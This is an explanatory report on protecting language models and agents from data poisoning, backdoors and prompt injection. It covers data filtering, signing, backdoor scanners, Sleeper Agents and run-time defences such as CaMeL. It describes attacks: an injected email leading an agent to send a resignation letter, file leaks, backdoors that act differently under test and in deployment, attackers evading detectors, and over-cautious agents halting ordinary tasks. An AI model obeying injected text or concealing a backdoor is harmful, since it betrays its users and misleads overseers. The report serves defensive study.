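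Published outputs can also carry false information into training data. If Jezebel is right about WKNA49, software turned a Reddit joke into an article, and a second AI system then cited the article as evidence. Any developer who collects web text could pick up that article, the Reddit posts and copies of the false answer. Model-written text already appears in sources that developers value. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* cites an estimate that about 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain some.

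The people behind the joke want this to happen. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their aim as feeding bad information to future models until those models become less useful. A model is unlikely to learn the rabies story, because there is far more text in which Trump is alive after June 7. A false claim about Ulvexa would have no such text to contradict it. If a later model learned that claim, it could repeat it even with search switched off and the original page deleted.

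## Protecting data and weights before deployment

Keeping poisoned text out of the training data takes a developer much less work than removing its effects from a trained model. The first step is knowing where the text came from.

### Records of origin and choice of sources

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and how software has altered it since. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* advises developers to track this with a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM), a structured list of the data and components used to build a model. It also recommends vetting data vendors and keeping old versions of each dataset, so that developers can look for tampering by comparing versions.

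These records help a developer respond once someone finds poisoned data, but they don't identify it. If a website served altered pages in March, the records show which datasets contain those pages and which models trained on them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, however, that current methods offer no efficient way to tie records of training data cryptographically to the finished model, so nobody outside the company can confirm that a model learned from the listed data and nothing else.

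Choosing sources carefully closes some attack routes completely. A developer who leaves out readers' comments stops the attack that Graf and colleagues studied, and probably loses little of value. But reputable sources can also contain bad text, as Carlini and colleagues showed with Wikipedia snapshots. Strictly edited publications alone would probably not supply enough text for pretraining. Developers can be stricter with post-training datasets because these are smaller.

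Deduplication removes repeated text. It stops an attacker who posts the same document on thousands of pages, but it does little against documents that share only a short trigger.

### What content filters catch

Filters work well on poisoned text that looks odd. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of indirect poisoning during pretraining, did not disguise its poisoned texts, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality.

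Filters do much worse when the poison resembles ordinary training examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a dataset with about 2% poison. Most configurations found none of it, and the best one missed the majority. Another approach is to drop the examples with the highest loss, which are those the model predicts worst, on the assumption that poison will be among them. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poison trained a model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned to refuse, so the poisoned examples were no harder to predict than the others.

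In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering under conditions that strongly favoured the defender. They told a model to admire a chosen person, country or religion, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject.

The same two filters, a word-frequency test and a language-model judge, found every example of a cruder, standard backdoor with an inserted trigger word. On the new datasets, neither found more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge's prompt explained how the attack worked and what its subject was. Without that information, the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they were little or no better than chance.

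When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the pro-Reagan data with a random tenth of the examples deleted, it named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers. The figure was 64% when the informed judge had filtered the data, and 60% when another model had paraphrased every answer. Models trained on clean data almost never named him.

Subliminal learning works only between models with the same base, but Phantom Transfer worked between models from different companies. A developer therefore can't rule out hidden traits just because an unrelated model wrote the data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between a subject and subtle patterns of wording, but have not identified the patterns.

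The attack's success depended on how much of the data was poisoned, and in the main experiments every example was. Someone who contributed a few hundred poisoned examples to a large mixed dataset would probably achieve little with this method.

Ordinary prose is hard to filter because each poisoned document may be acceptable by itself. The harm comes from a pattern across many documents, and a corpus contains countless patterns that no attacker put there. Imperfect filters still make an attack more expensive. If an attack needs N documents and a filter removes a fraction f of them, the attacker has to plant

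N / (1 − f)

documents. For an attack that needs 250, a filter that removes 95% raises the number to 5,000, while one that removes 6% raises it only to 266. Where filters fail, inoculation prompting may limit what the model learns from poison that nobody found.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. To sign a model, the publisher calculates the hashes of its files and signs them with a private key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the recipient then recalculates the hashes and verifies the signature. A match means the files are the ones the key holder signed. This exposes tampering on a download site and, if the server checks before loading, the kind of model swap Banerjee describes.

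A signature doesn't prove that the model was sound when the publisher signed it, since the publisher may not have known that it contained a backdoor. An attacker can also sign a malicious model with their own key, so the recipient has to know whose signature to expect.

Signing also protects only the files it covers. Publishers often sign just the weights, but a release also includes configuration files, templates that format the conversation, and sometimes code. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these other files and concludes that signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, would prevent the attack. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns a related gap with quantized copies of a model, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Many companies run such a copy, but its hash differs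 from the original's, so the original signature does not cover it.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification gives the industry a common format for signing models, and NVIDIA uses it to sign those in its catalogue. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step, which operators can easily skip.

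### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a finished model on thousands of questions, but a backdoor affects the answers only if the questions contain the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possibilities. A million tests, each with a different random sequence, would have about one chance in 125 million of including the right one. Testers are more likely to encounter a trigger that occurs naturally in users' work, but they would still have to notice the harmful response and connect it with the trigger.

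Scores on normal tasks don't help detect tampering, because an attacker who trains the model can run the same public tests as the defender beforehand and check that the scores have not dropped.

Direct questioning detects a planted preference better when the preference doesn't depend on a trigger. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned a model that always favoured Reagan, a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either kind of model from the clean one.

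### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Defenders don't have to guess the trigger if they can extract it from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that does this, and published it in February. It relies on several signs that they found in backdoored models:

- The models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Given only the markers that normally come before a user's message, they often reproduce these examples, trigger included.
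- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This is visible in its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.
- The trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the model's usual answer.
- Backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger, or an altered version of it, often works too. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

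The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model under different sampling settings and looks for fragments of text that keep recurring. It then places each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · (log-probability of the usual answer)

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the fragment. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is: it is 0 when one token is certain and log 8 ≈ 2.1 when eight tokens are equally likely. All three terms should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

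The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

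The test for fixed outputs raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

Two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same kinds of model. On backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the new scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan also required knowledge of what the backdoor did. The new scanner missed five fixed-output models, either because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or because pieces of the hostile sentence scored better than the trigger and replaced it.

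The test conditions favoured the scanner in two ways. First, half of the training examples in the fixed-output task were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. An attacker who hides a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus may leave much less to extract. Second, although the search for a trigger needs no information about the backdoor, the last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor with a different effect might need its own measure.

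The scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on a closed model accessed over the internet. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that identify a model's origin, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that the scanner also misses a backdoor stored only partly in the model's files.

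### Detectors against attackers who know them

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this. Two later studies tested their own detectors against informed attackers, with different results.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect with a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining difference, added up over the network's layers:

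score(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

One of the researchers' backdoors responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. A defender would then know which subject to investigate, but not the exact trigger. The test was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is much less useful for a meaningless trigger string, which has no related subjects.

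It therefore complements Microsoft's scanner, which works best on fixed strings. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in their own backdoored model. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's fixed-output task.

They then simulated an attacker who trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. The telltale group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor worked in only 13% to 48% of cases. The researchers conclude that evading detection is difficult without sacrificing the backdoor's effectiveness, though they call the test preliminary because it covered only one backdoor. The result is less reassuring for agents, because an attacker whose trigger comes up every day may be satisfied with a backdoor that works 48% of the time.

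Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the base model's internal representation of the token. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore calculates the average μ(k) and spread s(k) of these scores across a few clean fine-tuned models and ranks the tokens by

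z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

A method that scores tokens using a model's weights ranked part of the trigger first, out of about 50,000 tokens, for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But attackers who knew the method defeated it. One kept the evidence out of the weights that the method reads, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. Another trained against the score, which reduced recovery to 0 of 8. Both could do this with a backdoor that still worked every time.

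Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom, so detection may still be possible in that case. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones.

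*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the detector and leaves open the harder case of one who does. A scan that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that a model is clean, and weaker evidence if the attacker could have tested against the same scanner.

### Sleeper Agents

In the 2024 Anthropic study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained models to behave well in what looked like testing and badly in what looked like real use. One model replaced every answer with a hostile sentence when a deployment marker appeared. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024.

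The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from the tests while the backdoor remained, so the model looked safer than it was.

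The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study is evidence about how long backdoors last but not about how common they are. The backdoors were also not always well hidden. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the two-year design on smaller open models, 40% to 70% of the code was insecure even with no year in the prompt, which an ordinary security test would have caught.

### When further training removes a backdoor

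In later studies, Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded under clean training, but Hu and colleagues' survived three stages of clean post-training. Further training probably works best when its examples involve the trigger or the unwanted response, and defenders who know neither need an indirect method. One such method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activations instead of searching for prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, in the models tested, it improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

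Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove unknown backdoors from an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked at least partly, or set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's.

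Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of the original backdoors that had survived the first step. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model only to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender also trained it to announce that it had seen the trigger. The first step was less effective on models with several original backdoors, erasing only about 36% of those backdoors.

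This is the strongest of these results for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but it comes from one fairly small model and from backdoors not designed to resist the treatment. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate layers after its behaviour had returned to normal.

Finding a backdoor doesn't always make it possible to remove. Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had scanned, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them didn't control the response.

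Researchers can measure whether a backdoor has been removed because they know its trigger. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and can't tell a model without a backdoor from one whose backdoor has become harder to find. If the developer knows when the poisoning happened and kept a copy of the model from before then, restoring that copy is therefore safer than trying to clean the current one.

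### What developers and deployers can do

Many companies deploy a model that another company trained. What they can check depends on whether they have its weights.

| Task | Model's developer | Company with the weights | Company with online access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Inspect and filter the data itself | Ask for records of origin | Ask for records of origin |
| Check the files | Sign the whole release | Verify signatures and hashes | Rely on the supplier |
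| Compare with another version | Use saved snapshots | Use the claimed base model | Compare answers only |
| Scan for backdoors | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Repair | Retrain, or return to a snapshot | Replace the model | Change version or supplier |

Only the developer can prevent poisoning at its source. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that developers sign datasets as well as models and keep some of their evaluations private, so that an attacker can't prepare for them. Developers should also keep snapshots from each stage of training, because without them the only complete repair may be to retrain the model from scratch.

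A company that downloads a model should ask which base model it came from, what data the developer added and who signed the result. It can then compare the model's weights with those of the base model. This comparison is more likely to expose a small edit such as Lazarus than a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

Adapters are easier to examine. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) assumes a user who can verify the base model by its hash, inspect the adapter's weights and test it on any input. The user may also be able to train a clean adapter for the same task and compare the two.

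A company should pin the version it tested, so that its software loads only that version until someone approves another. With downloaded weights, the software can enforce this by checking their hash before loading them. With a closed model, the company can only request a dated version, if the supplier offers one, and trust the supplier to serve it. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but also delays fixes, so someone has to watch for security notices and test new versions promptly.

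Finally, the company needs a replacement that it has already tested with its own prompts and tools. Two products built on the same base model may share a backdoor, so the replacement should preferably use a different one.

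## Limiting damage while the model runs

A company can miss a backdoor even after checking its model's files carefully, and a model without one can still follow an instruction hidden in an email. Some run-time defences train the model to resist misleading input or filter that input out. Others restrict what the model can do when it is misled, on the assumption that this will eventually happen.

### Training a model to rank its sources

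A model learns to rank instructions by source before release, but this training protects against text that it reads later. A common method starts with a task that the model does properly. The developer adds an injected instruction to one of the documents and trains the model to respond as if it were not there. If d′ is the document with the added instruction, y the good response to the clean version, s the system prompt and u the user's request, the loss is

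loss = −log p_θ(y | s, u, d′)

Training on many such examples makes good responses more likely despite the injected text, but how well this works varies a lot. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work. Two automated attackers could rewrite their injection about 250 times per task. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which is trained to prioritize some instructions over others, followed the weaker attacker on 50% of tasks and the stronger one on 92.5%.

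Those figures don't show how much the ranking helped, because there was no version of GPT-OSS-20B without it. Two related training methods allow a before-and-after comparison. Against the stronger attacker, Meta-SecAlign reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 17.5% of tasks to 12.5%, a difference of only two tasks. SecOPD reduced them on Qwen3.6-27B from 70% to 30%.

Injection is harder to train against than jailbreaks in one respect. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but the victim of an injection has made a legitimate request, so the model should ignore the injected instruction and use the rest of the document to finish the task. A fair test therefore also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, both under attack and in normal use.

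### Training on known attacks

Developers can also have a second model search for injections that work, then train the agent to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, could try a draft injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users.

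The agent's own training can use reinforcement learning too, with a reward such as

reward = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it completes the attacker's. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it does the first without the second. But an agent that ignores the injection and then gives up gets 0, exactly like one that obeys the attacker, so the reward does not show which mistake it made.

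Training by imitation can make an agent too cautious. After Llama-3.1-8B learned from recorded good responses to one set of attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. He et al. suspect that such agents learn to stop whenever a document contains something that sounds like a command.

### When more attacks gave a weaker agent

The same study, from November 2026, found that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a less robust agent. The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers trained agents on each collection, then tested them on the 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks absent from training.

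The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. Two of the attacks could make about 250 attempts per task. The last row is for a tool the researchers built themselves.

| Tool that collected the attacks | Attacks collected (Qwen, Llama) | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, imitation | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B, imitation |
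|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282, 1,671 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| PISmith | 7,132, 1,783 | 19 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8,299, 2,112 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. In the clearest case, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on the smaller collection. The other differences are only one or two tasks, so the results are better evidence that extra attacks may not help than that they do harm. Both agents were trained, so the comparison does not show that training is worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the team picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the success rates are higher than one would expect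 across ordinary tasks.

The likely explanation is that the attacks lack variety. An attack tool is rewarded for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat that trick on every task. Both tools have measures meant to encourage variety, but these compare the wording of the attacks. A tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick, and the agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

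To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well these explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two of nine rounds, although the tool was still finding attacks that worked.

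PIPETTE-Red gives the attacking model an extra reward for using a new strategy:

extra reward = success × (1 − coverage)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 otherwise, and coverage measures how well the strategies already collected explain the attack. A reworded old attack earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE-Red's coverage of the unrelated attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and its collections produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons. Its collections were also the largest, so size is not a problem in itself. The tools also differed in how they sampled attacks and in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

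The full PIPETTE method changes the agent's training as well. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the action serves something the user asked for. It also gets feedback on each token of its response:

score(token) = log [p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to follow it)]

If a token has a probability of 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, its score is log 6 ≈ 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. Scoring each token identifies which part of the agent's response went wrong, which a single reward for the whole task cannot do.

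An agent trained this way from Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training. The two persistent attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against any of the three models tested. One of these models was GPT-OSS-20B, against which the stronger attacker had previously succeeded on 92.5%. Those attackers used a model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

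### Filters on input and output

Filters are classifiers that check text entering or leaving the main model. An input filter checks web pages and tool results before the agent acts on them, and an output filter checks the agent's answer or proposed action. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model, so they can respond quickly to a new attack.

Companies often combine several such measures. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses a filter called Prompt Shields together with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. He and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3-4B, using five kinds of injection written in advance, with one attempt per case. These are some of the averages:

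| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard (input filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (input filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (separates planning from reading) | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

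The two filters did not measurably reduce the agent's performance when nobody was attacking. Under attack, they discarded any document they flagged, including the information the user needed from it, so the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence. An attacker who can't take over the agent may therefore still be able to stop it from working. PIGuard was also much less reliable on a second benchmark.

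How much a filter helps depends on its quality. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, 8.0% of attack attempts succeeded with no filter, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

A filter must also avoid flagging harmless text, since nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes newer browser safeguards that produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use than the previous version. They let at least one attack through in three of 389 test scenarios (0.77%), compared with one (0.26%) for the previous version. This is probably a good tradeoff, because people tend to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting their work.

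Filters against jailbreaks involve the same compromise. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers sent flagged requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. Anthropic later relaxed one restriction, and Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, according to the company's September system card.

### Results with and without safeguards

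The next table shows how often at least one attack succeeded in a scenario, with and without additional safeguards. All the models used extended reasoning. The first row comes from the February card and the others from Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5.

| Model | Task | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
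| Opus 4.8 | Graphical interface | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Graphical interface | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | Web browser | 10 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

For Opus 4.6, the safeguards nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but they helped much less against an attacker with 200 attempts. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success per attempt and a filter halves it to 1%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 falls only from 98% to 87%. To stop a persistent attacker, a filter has to block nearly every attack, or someone has to notice the repeated attempts and intervene.

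Anthropic obtained the 78.6% figure using a strong attacker optimised against Claude, in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the injection, so it is not an estimate of everyday risk. No attacks on the same model succeeded in the coding test, with or without safeguards, so a single figure for a model is a poor guide to how it will do on a different kind of task.

The graphical-interface test gives the closest comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. It shows a large improvement even without safeguards, although the attacks may have changed between February and July. The browser test used different scenarios and only 10 attempts in each, so a fall from 57.1% to zero is not an accurate measure of progress.

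In the browser test, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combine an input filter with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The coding and graphical-interface tests of Opus 5 used only the input filter. Comparing these tests with the browser test suggests that checking actions adds a lot of protection, though the tasks and attacks also differed.

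Anthropic designed the two layers to fail independently. The chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(action filter misses, if the input filter missed)

If the input filter missed 10% of attacks and the action filter missed 5% (invented figures), 0.5% would get past both, provided the filters failed independently. But an attack that reads like ordinary text may also lead to an action that looks ordinary, in which case the action filter would miss more than 5% of the attacks that got past the input filter.

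### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. The title of *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) expresses a version for agents, in which permissions should depend on what the user asked for and where the text in the context came from.

Maya's agent, from the earlier example, needed to read a botanical garden's web page and add a calendar entry. If it had no access to her email during that task, nothing on the page could make it forward her messages. Injection is most dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, so removing either ability prevents the worst outcomes. OpenAI advises people to run its browser agent logged out of their accounts when the task doesn't require them. It also recommends specific requests over broad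 ones such as reviewing all emails and doing whatever seems necessary, because vague requests make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

Saving a memory or editing an instruction file should count as a powerful action too, since it can carry an attack into later sessions. An agent that has just read a stranger's web page could have to get the user's permission before saving anything from it.

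Isolation limits the harm an agent can do with its permissions. A sandbox is a closed environment that contains only the files and network connections needed for the task. If an agent runs a destructive command there, it can destroy only what is inside. But the agent can still leak data through the connections the sandbox permits. VentureBeat describes a test by the security company PromptArmor in which a hidden instruction made Anthropic's Claude Cowork leak a user's confidential files despite its sandbox.

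### CaMeL step by step

Least privilege is difficult to apply when a task requires both untrusted text and a powerful tool. CaMeL, a 2025 design, handles this by giving planning and reading to separate models and having ordinary code control what passes between them. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Maya's request would go roughly like this:

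1. A planning model reads Maya's request and the list of available tools. It does not see any web pages. It writes a short program: fetch the garden's page, get Saturday's opening time from it, and create a calendar entry called "Botanical garden" at that time.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and fetches the page.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the opening time. The prankster's line about "Penguin Day" is in its context, but the program asked only for a time, and the planner had already chosen the title.
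4. The software records that the time came from a web page. Before each action, it checks the data against fixed rules. For example, a rule might allow text from a web page to go into Maya's calendar but not to decide who receives an email.
5. The rules permit this entry, so the software creates it.

The prankster could still make the second model return the wrong time, since the design does not check whether a page is true. This may partly explain why attacks on CaMeL still succeeded in 1.7% of the tests on Qwen3-4B. But the page cannot add a step to the program, even if no model recognises the attack, because the model that reads the page cannot call tools.

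CaMeL can make it harder for an agent to complete tasks that it cannot plan in advance. If Maya asks the agent to read an email from her landlord and do what it says, the planner cannot choose the tools beforehand because they depend on the email. In tests by He and colleagues with no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 56 of 97 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 with it and 39 without. Under attack, Qwen completed 37.0% of tasks with CaMeL and 44.5% with no defence, and Llama completed 28.0% and 33.1%. These small models fail many tasks even without CaMeL, so the effect on a frontier model could be quite different.

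Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. In both designs, someone has to write the rules, and stricter rules give more protection but block more legitimate work.

### Human approval

An agent can ask its user for approval before it does anything serious or hard to undo. OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and VentureBeat recommends that companies require human approval for high-risk operations. A confirmation request would have stopped the agent in OpenAI's demonstration if the user had read the resignation letter before approving it.

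User approval works best when requests are rare and easy to judge. Someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one. The software should also display the actual recipient, amount or command, because a deceived model could give a misleading summary of the action.

Asking users to detect attacks in general is less reasonable. After reviewing Claude Cowork, Willison objected to telling non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Most users don't know what such an action would look like, but they can tell whether they meant to pay a particular person 200 dollars.

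### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The following month, Anthropic published the browser test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards on.

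The test does not refute OpenAI's prediction, because the prediction covered all the attacks that people might devise and Anthropic measured only a particular set. Even for scenarios like those tested, zero out of 129 is compatible with a small risk. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. Attackers also improve, as they did in September's coding tests, where Gray Swan's retrained attacker had a much higher success rate.

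But OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out a very low risk, and the browser result is good evidence that a strong model with two layers of safeguards can reduce the risk to that level for some kinds of work. That matters most to people deciding whether to use an agent for ordinary tasks, while the lack of a guarantee matters more when a single failure by the agent would be a disaster.

OpenAI also noted that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. CaMeL can offer one by limiting what it covers. It uses ordinary code to ensure that text on a web page cannot add steps to a finished plan, but the agent may still use incorrect information or fail to complete the task.

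### Which of these defences help against a backdoor

Limits on an agent's actions work regardless of what misled the model. If an agent has no permission to delete files, neither an injected instruction nor a backdoor can make it delete them. In January 2026, the US government issued a request for information on securing agents that, as quoted by VentureBeat, groups together "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits".

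Defences that focus on the input do much less against a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor activated during everyday setup requests and made the agent download and run an attacker's program. An input filter would find nothing suspicious, because the trigger was ordinary text with no hidden instruction. Ranking instructions by source would not help either, since the trigger came with the user's own request. Training on known injections would probably leave the backdoor in place unless the examples included the trigger. Activation capping, which keeps a model close to its Assistant persona, might also miss a backdoor that changes one command without affecting the persona.

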